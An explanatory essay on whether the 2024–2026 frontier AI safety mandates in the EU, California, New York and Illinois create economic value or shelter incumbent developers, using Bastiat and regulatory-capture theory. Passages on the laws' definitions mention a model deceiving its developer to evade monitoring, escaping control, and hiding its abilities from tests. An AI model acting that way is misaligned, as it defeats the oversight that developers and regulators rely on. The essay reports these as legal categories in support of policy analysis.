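# Mandated AI Safety Compliance: Does It Create Economic Value or Protect Incumbents?

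## The question and the laws behind it

A compliance mandate is a legal duty to do safety work, such as testing a product, writing down its risks, reporting accidents, or paying an outsider to check. Drug makers, airlines and listed companies have had such duties for decades. Between 2024 and 2026, lawmakers in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois placed them on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

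Illinois went furthest by requiring the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), on 6 July 2026. No other state had required such audits, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic, which makes Claude, will have to pay for the audits. Both supported the bill throughout, and it passed the state's House by 110 votes to 0, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*.

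Some observers took this support as a sign of responsibility. In an opinion piece in The Korea Times, James and Chase Malackowski thought it rare enough "to be worth pausing over" that regulated companies sided with the legislators regulating them. (The two founded a firm that sells AI assurance, so the law may bring them customers.) Startups saw a cost they might one day have to pay. In Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026), Jeremy Kudon, who runs a coalition of small AI companies called the American Innovators Network, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers. His objection raises the suspicion that large developers welcome a cost they can afford but challengers can't.

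Kudon's complaint is weaker than it sounds. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires an audit only of a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose corporate group took in more than $500 million the year before. A startup without a lawyer earns far less than that. His point about growth is stronger, because the revenue threshold is a fixed dollar amount in a market that is expanding very fast. The count of operations also includes further training on top of an existing model, so on Kudon's reading, a small firm that adapts someone else's large model could count as a "frontier developer." It would then owe the law's lighter duties, but no audit until its revenue crossed the threshold.

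### Value and advantage

The argument over SB 315 runs two questions together. One is whether the rule does more good than harm, counting everybody. The other is who ends up better off and who worse. An answer to either leaves the other open, because a rule can save many lives and also shelter incumbents (the firms already established in a market), while a pointless rule can land on the incumbents alone. Here is a simple case of each combination:

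| | Incumbents gain on their rivals | Incumbents gain nothing, or lose |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits exceed costs** | Crash tests for every new car model prevent many deaths, but a test costs a small maker as much as a large one. | Only the largest AI developers must report break-ins, and every other firm learns which hole to close. |
| **Costs exceed benefits** | Every AI developer, whatever its size, must file a 300-page risk report that no official reads. | Only the largest developers must file the same unread report. |

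OpenAI's and Anthropic's support is weak evidence of which cell the law belongs in, because companies could sensibly back a rule in any cell except the last. They might fear an accident that would ruin the whole industry, or they might already be doing what the rule requires. Proof that SB 315 favours the two companies would show which column the law belongs in, but not which row.

Five terms from economics help distinguish the questions. An externality is a harm or benefit to people outside a transaction that the price doesn't reflect. If a terrorist makes a pathogen with a chatbot's help, the subscription price doesn't reflect the victims' deaths. Externalities are the main economic argument for compulsory safety work, because a developer that bears only part of the harm has reason to spend too little on preventing it.

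A resource cost is labour, computing power or time that society can no longer use for anything else. For example, an engineer who spends March assembling an audit file cannot spend it fixing software. A transfer moves money from one party to another without using up resources. When Illinois collects a $1 million fine, the developer loses $1 million and the state gains it. Transfers cancel out when calculating whether society gains from a rule, so only resource costs are weighed against its benefits. But transfers matter a great deal in determining who gains.

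Rent is income above what it takes to bring a good or service to market, and it often comes from restricted competition. Suppose only two firms were qualified to audit AI developers, and each charged $3 million for work it would do for $1 million. The extra $2 million is rent, and the developers' customers may pay some of it. If the $3 million price is the same for every developer, it is also a fixed cost, one that does not grow with the size of the firm. It would take 0.6 percent of a year's revenue from a company at the $500 million line and 0.006 percent from one with $50 billion. Lawmakers usually address this heavier burden on smaller firms with a size threshold, a level of revenue or computing below which a firm is exempt.

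### What a mandate can require

Risk documentation is the core of the American laws. A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it decides a model has become dangerous and what it does then. The framework must also cover the security of the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it learned in training) and the risks of using the model inside the company. California and Illinois both define "catastrophic risk" as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. Developers choose their own danger thresholds, and the state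 can fine them for breaking their own frameworks, so they have a reason to promise little. The California text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Compared with what would have happened without the law, the duty probably adds less work and less safety at the leading companies than its length suggests.

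Capability testing measures whether a model can do harmful things, such as walking a novice through the production of a pathogen. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to get past the model's safeguards. Both take specialists' time and a lot of computing power. Article 55 of the EU's 2024 AI Act directly requires evaluations, including adversarial testing, of models in the Act's upper tier. The Illinois and California statutes require this work indirectly. A large developer must describe how it assesses dangerous capabilities and publish a summary of the results with each new frontier model, but neither statute prescribes a particular test. Developers' own tests have already produced worrying results. According to Shaw Local, Scott Wisor, policy director of the nonprofit Secure AI, testified in Illinois that three leading companies had reported that their models could give meaningful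 help in building a biological weapon.

Incident reporting rules require developers to tell the authorities when something has gone badly wrong. Illinois allows 72 hours and California 15 days, but both shorten the deadline to 24 hours when someone faces imminent death or serious injury. Filing a report costs little, so the value of the duty depends on what counts as an incident, and the definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. One category does apply before anyone is hurt. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The public cannot obtain individual reports through records requests. Officials will compile anonymised summaries for lawmakers, starting in January 2027 in California and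 by January 2029 in Illinois.

In a third-party audit, an outside body checks the developer's account of itself. Under SB 315, the auditor assesses the company's internal controls and its compliance with the act's framework section, which includes following its own framework. The audit does not certify that a model is safe. The auditor may see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but it may not tie the fee to the result, and neither may hold a financial interest in the other. Ninia Linero of TechNet, a technology trade group, objected in committee that private actors would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. California and Virginia passed measures in 2026 on who may do such audits, as Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid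 the foundation for third-party audits* describes.

### The duties as of December 2026

The state laws share a template. California's SB 53 came first and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act reached its final form in March 2026. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026) describes the two tiers that all three states now use, with the heaviest obligations on "large frontier developers". The EU also sorts models into tiers, but by computing power, with no revenue threshold.

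| Law | Who is covered | Size threshold | Main duties | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Heavier duties where the law presumes "systemic risk", above 10²⁵ operations | All: technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data. Upper tier: model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
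| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Transparency reports, incident reports; large developers also a framework and risk summaries | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Fuller duties above $500 million | Disclosures, published risk framework, incident reports | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
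| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Fuller duties above $500 million | As in California, plus a yearly disclosure statement, fees and an independent audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU's computing threshold is a tenth of the American one, so its upper tier covers more models. That gap will matter less with time. Only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶ operations when Mondaq covered the Illinois law in mid-2026, but the analysts it cites expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. As more developers pass the computing threshold, the $500 million revenue threshold will become the main thing separating the largest companies from the rest. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, the first by 1 January 2027.

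Penalties differ far more than duties do. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the EU's ceiling is $1.5 billion. Illinois can fine the same company $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which would barely affect its finances. New York's ceilings were originally $10 million and $30 million, but lawmakers lowered them to be closer to other states' limits, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In its analysis of SB 53, the California Legislature describes the $1 million penalty as applying to large frontier developers, and the main penalty clause in Illinois also covers only them. Smaller frontier developers in those two states therefore have duties but do not face these fines.

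Illinois also makes the large developers share the cost of administering the act. Unlike a fine, this fee reflects a resource cost because it pays for officials' time. New York has a new office within its Department of Financial Services that can write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In practice, all three laws reach beyond their state's borders, because a developer that wants customers in the state has to comply wherever its engineers work. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the result a de facto national standard in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

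The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of company promises that covers some of the same ground as these laws. President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The companies promised to maintain internal controls, engage an external auditor and set up a board committee, the Associated Press reported that month in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. NDTV Profit describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable, while Trump called it "morally binding". Its auditor resembles the one in Illinois, but a company that dismisses its auditor breaks no law and pays no fine. The accord also doesn't bind developers that decline to sign, and if safety work is expensive, they can undercut signatories that keep their promises. A mandate removes this advantage for every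 firm above its threshold.

Since October the main dispute has been over whether Congress will override state AI laws. The attempts to override them so far have been executive actions rather than statutes, including a December 2025 order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge the laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new state requirements on developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Representative Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, is reworking it to displace only weaker state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Anthropic had privately shared a draft bill that would override state disclosure, evaluation and incident-reporting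 laws (Ramzanali and Lenhart, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, 2026). After criticism, the company promised to rewrite parts of it.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah legislator Doug Fiefia and privacy advocate Alan Butler, speaking at a Washington panel on 1 December, both doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. The third panelist, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, expected some movement and warned that differing state rules burden small businesses most. If Fiefia and Butler are right, the New York law and the first part of the Illinois law will take effect in January with no federal statute to replace them.

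## Bastiat's obstacle-as-cause argument applied to compliance spending

From 2028 the Illinois law will give auditors work they would not otherwise have had, which could be mistaken for a benefit of the law. Governments already describe AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems and vouching for them, as a source of jobs and growth. *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*, a UK government press release for the launch of a plan for the sector, said the plan would look to "add billions of pounds to the economy and create scores of new jobs". The plan itself, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), describes a sector that "could provide many more jobs in the future". *AB 1405* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill to register AI auditors, lists as a point in the bill's favour that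 it would "help promote this burgeoning industry".

Both governments gave reasons besides jobs. The British argued that assurance makes customers more willing to use AI, and the Californians argued that it builds public trust. Neither proposal forced anyone to buy an audit, but a mandate makes the jobs argument more tempting because it guarantees auditors their customers. Frédéric Bastiat, a French economist who campaigned against tariffs, published a reply to this kind of reasoning in 1845.

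### The argument in the text

Bastiat's reply, "Obstacle and Cause," takes up barely three pages. It appeared in the *Journal des économistes* that April and became the second chapter of a book at the end of the year, according to the publishing history in *The Collected Economic Sophisms of Frédéric Bastiat* (2015). Another English translation is titled *The Obstacle Mistaken for the Cause*, which is a fair summary of the argument.

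In *Economic Sophisms*, Bastiat starts with a traveller who wants to go a hundred leagues. Mountains, rivers, swamps and highwaymen lie in the way, and he must either struggle past them himself or pay others to help him. He would be better off if they weren't there. Hunger, cold and disease are obstacles of the same kind. Someone living alone would have to fight them all, but in society people divide the work, each fighting one obstacle for everyone and relying on others for the rest.

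The division of labor changes how people see obstacles. A physician earns more when illness is common and severe. The shipowner profits from distance, the teacher from ignorance, and the notary, who certifies documents, from "possible bad faith". Bastiat concludes that "each profession has an immediate interest in the continuation, even the extension" of the obstacle it deals with. He doesn't mean this as an accusation, and in the previous chapter he says he likes to believe that physicians would welcome a universal cure, though as human beings and not as physicians.

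Each trade does profit from the obstacle it removes, but theorists wrongly conclude that a country grows rich by having more obstacles, and that labour itself is wealth. They overlook the people who pay. A patient is poorer by the amount of the physician's fee and has had the illness as well. Statesmen act on the theory when they keep out cheap foreign iron so that their countrymen will have the work of producing it.

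In the next chapter, Bastiat gives prices for the iron. The same weight cost 8 francs in England and 16 in France. If a day's labour costs a franc, France could have obtained the iron by trade for eight days' work, but its trade restrictions made it work sixteen. Anyone who measures wealth by labour has to conclude that France doubled its wealth by working twice as long for the same iron.

The same reasoning would justify banning machinery. Coopers make wine barrels by hand, someone invents a machine that fells the oak and turns it into finished barrels, and the coopers' income falls. A legislator who thinks the coopers' work is the benefit should ban the machine. Bastiat answers that labour is only a means. Coopers who no longer have to make barrels will turn to some other obstacle, and society will overcome two obstacles with the labour it used to need for one. He adds that the money wine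 growers used to spend on coopers can now pay for this other work.

An AI auditor is most like the notary, since clients pay both because people might not tell the truth. Some of these trades in AI already owe their existence or growth to a law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes the existence of many AI audit firms largely to a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of automated hiring tools. EY's *Testing, Inspection and Certification Study 2025* (2025) reports that several of the larger companies that test and certify products have begun to build services around the duties in the EU's AI Act. These firms have an interest in longer and stricter rules, which is a reason to check their claims but doesn't show that the rules are useless.

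Bastiat's examples include obstacles that exist whatever the law says, such as highwaymen, and obstacles the law creates, such as the high price of iron in France when the law kept foreign iron out. An audit mandate can involve both. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, and an auditor finds that the safeguard against this doesn't work, the auditor is like an armed escort protecting travellers from highwaymen. If the audit finds nothing and deters nothing, the auditor has only helped the developer past an obstacle the law created.

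### A $100 million audit bill

Suppose a law makes each of ten developers buy a $10 million audit every year, so auditors earn $100 million a year. The numbers are invented, but the Illinois law has a similar structure. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, presents that law as a move from transparency to verification. Assume for now that the whole $100 million is a resource cost.

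If the audits change nothing, society loses $100 million. The developers are $100 million poorer, and the auditors are no better off, because they could have earned the same elsewhere. The loss is what the auditors would otherwise have produced.

Now suppose the audits reduce expected harm, which is the cost of an accident multiplied by its probability, by $300 million. For example, the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident might fall from 5 percent to 2 percent. Society gains $200 million, the $300 million of prevented harm minus the $100 million of resources. The auditors' revenue is not a further benefit, because it is the same money the developers paid. Adding it would cancel the cost and make every audit look free, including the useless one.

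Suppose next that a simpler check, costing $2 million per developer, would have prevented the same harm. Society would have been $280 million better off than with no rule, compared with $200 million under the expensive audit. The audit therefore wastes $80 million, but anyone who compares it only with having no rule will miss the waste.

The $80 million is waste only if the auditors used that much labour and computing power. If they did $2 million of work for each developer and charged $10 million, the other $8 million is rent, and society's total wealth is the same as with the cheap check.

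| Case (all figures in $ million) | Auditors' revenue | Resources used up | Fall in expected harm | Society's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits change nothing | 100 | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| Audits prevent harm | 100 | 100 | 300 | +200 |
| A cheaper check prevents the same harm | 20 | 20 | 300 | +280 |
| Auditors do the cheaper check but charge the full price | 100 | 20 | 300 | +280 |

Auditors earn $100 million in three of the four rows, while the result for society ranges from a loss of $100 million to a gain of $280 million. A legislator can therefore learn almost nothing about whether the law is worth having from the size of the audit sector or the number of jobs in it. If audit revenue were itself a benefit, lawmakers could double that benefit by requiring two audits a year and increase it further by requiring audits of bakeries.

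### Real hazards, idle workers and shared knowledge

Supporters of AI audits will say that the danger is real, and Bastiat's argument does not dispute this. His later pamphlet *What Is Seen and What Is Not Seen* considers an army of 100,000 men that costs taxpayers 100 million francs. If the country needs the army for its security, he does not object, because the taxpayers are buying something. "The heresy begins", he writes, "when the sacrifice itself is represented as an advantage" on the ground that it brings profit to someone. Likewise, he argues that anyone who wants to create a public office should show that it is worth what it costs, and should not count the official's salary as a benefit.

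A legislator who votes for audits because they might stop a pathogen attack isn't making Bastiat's mistake. But the traveller pays for his own escort and will stop paying if the escort is no good, whereas a developer pays for protection that goes mostly to other people. The developer's complaints about the price are therefore poor evidence that the audit isn't worth having, and somebody has to estimate the harm it prevents.

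Bastiat's argument assumes that human labour "never remains unemployed", as he writes in the 1845 chapter, so idle labour is a valid objection to it. Suppose $40 million of the $100 million audit bill goes to people who would otherwise have had no work, and that they valued their free time at $10 million. The audits then use up only $70 million of resources. Society loses that $70 million if the audits are useless and gains $230 million if they prevent $300 million of harm. Unemployment lowers the cost of the audits, but the auditors' revenue still isn't a benefit to society.

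The pamphlet partly answers this. Discharging 100,000 soldiers puts them on the job market, but it also gives taxpayers back the 100 million francs that supported the soldiers, so the demand for workers rises along with the supply. This works if the taxpayers spend the money. In a deep recession they may hold on to it, and then a compulsory purchase can employ people whom nobody else would have hired, whose spending can create work for others. According to the introduction to Bastiat's collected *Sophisms*, the economist Joseph Schumpeter thought him a brilliant journalist but "no theorist", and on this point the criticism seems fair. Still, a recession is a reason for spending of almost any kind, so a legislator who wanted to put people to work would have no special reason to choose audits over vaccines or road repairs.

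There is also little sign that AI auditors are idle. The UK government reports that assurance providers struggle to find staff with the full range of skills, which will probably include machine learning, law and AI governance. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, complained to the California committee that the field lacked the resources to conduct AI audits. The Alliance dislikes mandatory audits and so has reason to stress the shortage, but the British government, which wants the sector to grow, describes a similar one. Many of these specialists could be making AI systems safer in other ways. If an audit takes an engineer away from research that would have protected people outside the company, society loses more than the price of the audit.

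Bastiat's barrel machine may soon have a modern counterpart. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* that, on plausible forecasts of AI progress, future AI systems will do many compliance tasks cheaply and without supervision. They argue that this would ease the supposed trade-off between reducing risk and allowing innovation, since rules that cost less to obey hold back less innovation. This is still a forecast, and cheaper automated checks are an improvement only if they catch as much as people did. But the prospect is a good test of anyone's reasons for supporting a mandate. Someone who supports audits for the jobs they create should want the software banned, while someone who supports them for safety should welcome it if it works, because the $100 million bill might fall to $20 million with no increase in harm.

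The idle-labour objection would be stronger if AI put large numbers of lawyers and accountants out of work, because more people would be available for compliance jobs. By then, however, the same systems could probably do much of that work, so hiring people to do it would mean deliberately choosing the slower method.

An audit may produce knowledge that people other than the buyer can use, such as a better way to test whether a model is hiding its abilities. If the ten audits turn up a method that saves other companies $30 million, that $30 million counts as a benefit. Society would then lose $70 million if the audits were useless and gain $230 million if they were useful. (These happen to match the idle-labour figures, but here the audits still use $100 million of resources.) Under the Porter hypothesis, well-designed rules can even prompt innovations that repay the regulated companies for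 the cost of complying.

Knowledge spreads only if someone releases it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes a proposal from Anthropic under which independent evaluators would publish a review of each developer's risk report, including any disagreement with its main claims, and withhold only confidential material. Such a rule should produce more shared knowledge than one that leaves the findings in the developer's files. The UK government says that Britain has few forums for joint research on assurance and that results need to reach the wider field.

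Bastiat's chapter doesn't cover shared knowledge, since each of his barrels serves one wine grower. But his method can account for it, because he insists on tracing all of a measure's effects, including benefits to strangers, which people easily overlook. So shared knowledge is an objection only to someone who cites Bastiat but counts nothing except the audit fee.

The same test applies to the British claim that assurance encourages people to use AI. If a hospital adopts a good diagnostic tool because an independent body has checked it, the patients' better health is a benefit separate from the checker's fee. But the hospital's confidence has to be deserved, and the UK government concedes that the quality of assurance services is currently unclear. It cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38 percent of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. An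 audit that persuades a hospital to trust a bad tool costs money and makes patients worse off.

Bastiat's argument therefore shows that money spent on audits is a cost. The cost is smaller than the bill if the auditors overcharge or would have been idle, and larger if the audits keep them from better safety work. The argument does not determine whether the benefit in the example should be $300 million or nothing, which depends on how likely the accident was without the audit and how often auditors find problems that developers have missed or hidden.

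## Economic theory of who gains from a safety rule

An audit could prevent $300 million of harm or none, depending partly on what the developer would have done without the law. A developer that expected testing to pay for itself would test anyway, so a mandate would add only paperwork. A mandate can therefore create value only when a precaution is worth its cost to society but not to the firm. Economists call such situations market failures, and four kinds could apply to AI.

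### Where a mandate can create value

Harm to third parties is the simplest case. Suppose a $10 million filter would stop a model from writing malware and so prevent $40 million of expected damage, of which $3 million would fall on the developer. The developer won't buy the filter, because it would spend $10 million to save $3 million. A law requiring the filter would create a net gain of $30 million for society as a whole. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) likens the side effects of large general-purpose models to environmental damage, the textbook case of an externality.

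Courts can deal with externalities too. If victims could always sue and collect in full, the developer would buy the filter without being told to. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) sets out four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and rules. Lawsuits work better where the firm knows more about its risks than officials do, and they cost less to run because courts act only after someone has been harmed. Rules work better where the firm could escape being sued or could not pay. These considerations conflict for AI, because developers know far more about their models than any official, but the victims of an epidemic would struggle to trace it to a conversation with a chatbot.

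A firm that couldn't pay for the harm from an accident has less reason to prevent one, as Shavell (1986) explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Suppose a $2 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. Expected harm would fall by $8 million, so the safeguard is worth having. But a startup with $50 million in assets can't lose more than $50 million. The safeguard would reduce its own expected loss by only $0.4 million, so it will skip it. A rule or compulsory insurance can change that calculation where the threat of a lawsuit can't.

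This argument counts against laws that exempt small firms, because a small firm with a dangerous model has the least to lose. It also applies to the largest developers if an accident could cost more than they are worth. Regulation and liability can usefully work together, because officials will misjudge some risks and courts will miss some harms.

Other harms fall on the buyer, who can't foresee them. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain how this can spoil a market. Suppose hospitals can buy a carefully built AI system, which costs $100 per user to provide and is worth $120 to them, or a carelessly built one, which costs $60 and is worth $70. If hospitals can't tell the two apart and half of the systems on sale are carelessly built, they will pay at most $95. The careful developer can't cover its costs at that price and leaves the market. Hospitals then realise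 that only carelessly built systems remain and will pay no more than $70. A certificate that costs $5 per user would bring the carefully built system back and leave a gain of $15 on each sale.

A careful developer would buy a safety certificate voluntarily, which weakens the case for a mandate. Once the best developer has a certificate, buyers will suspect those without one, so the next best has a reason to get one too. A mandate helps mainly if buyers can't judge the certificates either, or if developers use different tests whose results can't be compared. Voluntary certification also does little to protect people other than the buyer. A hospital, for example, has no reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help terrorists.

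Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes another reason to volunteer. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify developers that opted in, and those developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This protection would remove some of the pressure that lawsuits put on developers, so the certifiers would have to be strict enough to replace it. Ball includes safeguards to stop certifiers from competing by lowering their standards.

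Finally, competition can make it unprofitable for a developer to be careful. Suppose two developers each decide whether to delay a release for three months of testing. If both test, each earns $100 million. If only one tests, it earns $40 million, and the other earns $130 million because it reaches customers first. If neither tests, accidents and lost trust leave each with $80 million. Each developer earns more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, so both skip them and each earns $20 million less than if both had tested. A law that makes both test raises their profits, aside from the benefit to other people. A mutual promise to test would not work, because either developer could earn $30 million more by breaking it while the other kept it.

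Now suppose that customers distrust untested models, so that the developer that rushes alone earns $90 million instead of $130 million. Each developer would then rather test, provided the other does. A promise that each could verify would be enough, and a duty to disclose test results might provide it without requiring any particular test. Whether a voluntary agreement such as the White House accord can work therefore depends on how much a developer gains by breaking ranks. (Formal models of AI races add more rivals and uncertainty about how far ahead each one is.)

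Vipra and Korinek share the worry that competition leads developers to skimp on safety. They consider whether one responsible monopolist would be better than a race, since society would have more time to prepare. If so, protecting incumbents could be part of a rule's value. But they warn that a company can put profit ahead of its stated safety goals and that a concentrated market gives firms less reason to invest in quality. (Brookings, which published the paper, receives money from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon.) Companies that tried to slow down together might break competition law, which is a reason for a government to set the rule.

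### Why lawmakers might protect an industry instead

Even when a market failure makes a good rule possible, lawmakers may not pass one. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires regulation and has it run mainly for its own benefit. He reasoned that firms would rather have governments keep out new competitors than give them cash, because they would have to share the cash with every newcomer. He wrote that American oil import quotas cost consumers $5 billion a year, although the industry would have been equally happy with a $2.5 billion subsidy.

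Voters put up with rules that favor an industry at their expense because each voter loses too little to study the matter, while the industry has much at stake and can offer politicians votes and money. Frontier developers are few and rich, so on this theory they should be good at getting the rules they want.

Stigler's evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s, when railways feared competition from lorries, Texas and Louisiana allowed a lorry to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across 48 states, weight limits were higher where farmers owned many lorries and where long rail hauls made lorries less of a threat to railways. But limits were also higher where the roads were better, as one would expect if officials simply wanted to protect the roads. When he tried to explain which states licensed occupations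 early, most of his estimates were not statistically significant.

Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although people now identify it with the idea. A fiftieth-anniversary assessment in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness, though Stigler did allow for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards.

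Stigler also noticed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. The smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 percent. An exemption for small AI developers therefore doesn't prove that the industry had no part in shaping the law. However, none of the three state laws requires a licence to train a model, so they lack the direct control over entry that Stigler thought industries valued most.

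His colleague Sam Peltzman generalised the theory in 1976. In his model, officials set the price that wins them the most political support. Support rises with the industry's profit and falls as the price rises, because consumers object. Officials in the model never allow the full monopoly price, because a small cut from that price costs the industry almost nothing and still pleases consumers. They choose a price between what consumers and the industry want. New York's decision to keep its AI duties but cut its fines looks like a similar compromise, although a wish to match other states would also explain it.

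According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman later observed that even rules with real health or safety benefits can favour large firms. For example, American drug companies must prove that a new drug is safe and effective, and an established company can bear the cost far more easily than a small innovator.

Some of the public may want the same rule as the industry. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle wrote that when he reviewed draft regulations for the US government, he expected companies to oppose costly rules, but some were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of them. His title refers to laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they closed legal competitors for a day, and the Baptists' support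 gave politicians a respectable reason to do what the bootleggers wanted.

In AI, the Baptists would be safety campaigners, while large developers or audit firms could be the bootleggers. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has published the claim that AI incumbents often write the rules themselves, producing "well-meaning guardrails that double as moats". Yandle's theory can't establish what the companies have asked for, but their requests are on record. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called his own theory "crude".

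Regulators might also choose wasteful rules without any pressure from industry, because a uniform rule is easy to enforce and leaves an official fewer chances to make a mistake. American regulators told petrochemical plants to cut emissions by the same percentage at every chimney, although a single target for the whole plant would have achieved the same result more cheaply. An AI law might similarly require the same tests for a model that writes advertisements as for one that designs proteins.

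### When a costly rule is profitable

Yandle's companies feared losing rules that cost them money. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983), a US Federal Trade Commission working paper, showed how such a rule can be worth the expense. In its model, a dominant firm sets the price and a fringe of small firms follows it. If a rule raises the small firms' costs, they produce less, and the dominant firm can charge more without losing sales. It profits if the price rises by more than its own average cost. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may shut out rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. Another is a coal industry wage agreement that hurt small producers, which relied on labour, more than large ones, which relied on machines.

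If the dominant firm keeps its output the same, the price rises by

ΔMC × s(1 − m) / [s(1 − m) + d]

where ΔMC is the increase in what it costs a small rival to serve one more customer and m is the dominant firm's market share. The letters s and d measure how strongly rivals' output and customers' demand respond to price. Suppose a rule makes developers screen every conversation, which costs small rivals an extra $9 a year per subscriber. If the dominant firm has 60 percent of the market, s is 2 and d is 1, the price rises by $4. If the dominant firm has 10 million subscribers and can do the screening for $5 million in total, its average cost rises by only 50 cents. It gains $3.50 per subscriber, or $35 million. If customers readily gave up the product when the price rose, d would be large, the price would hardly move and the firm could lose money.

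An annual audit costs a rival the same amount however many customers it has, so a surviving rival has no reason to raise its price. The dominant firm therefore gains only if some rivals close or never start. An incumbent profits from a rule when the extra profit from higher prices or fewer rivals exceeds its own compliance cost.

Such a rule need not hurt every rival, or even raise prices. Salop and Scheffman (1986), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, show that if new firms can't enter, the small firms already in the market may gain too, because the price can rise by more than their average cost. They also show cases in which the price falls. Their measure of society's gain adds profits and consumers' benefits in the regulated market to a separate term for effects elsewhere, which they expected to be small for most regulations. For an AI safety rule, that term includes the benefit of preventing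 epidemics and cyberattacks, and it may outweigh everything else.

### A $5 million duty at three sizes

If an audit and the staff work it requires cost every developer $5 million a year, small companies would spend a larger share of their revenue on compliance than large ones. This supports Vipra and Korinek's warning that such fixed costs favour large companies.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost with an exemption up to $500 million |
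|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | 0% |
| Just over $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $20 billion | 0.025% | 0.025% |

Without an exemption, the rule might force the $50 million firm to close. If a fifth of its customers, who together spend $10 million a year, moved to the $20 billion firm, and half of that money were profit, the larger firm would recover its entire compliance cost, and any further profit would be a gain. But a firm that can't afford a $5 million audit probably can't afford to train a frontier model either. If a training run costs $200 million, the audit adds 2.5 percent to the cost of entering the market. The rule would do much more to exclude firms that adapt existing models cheaply.

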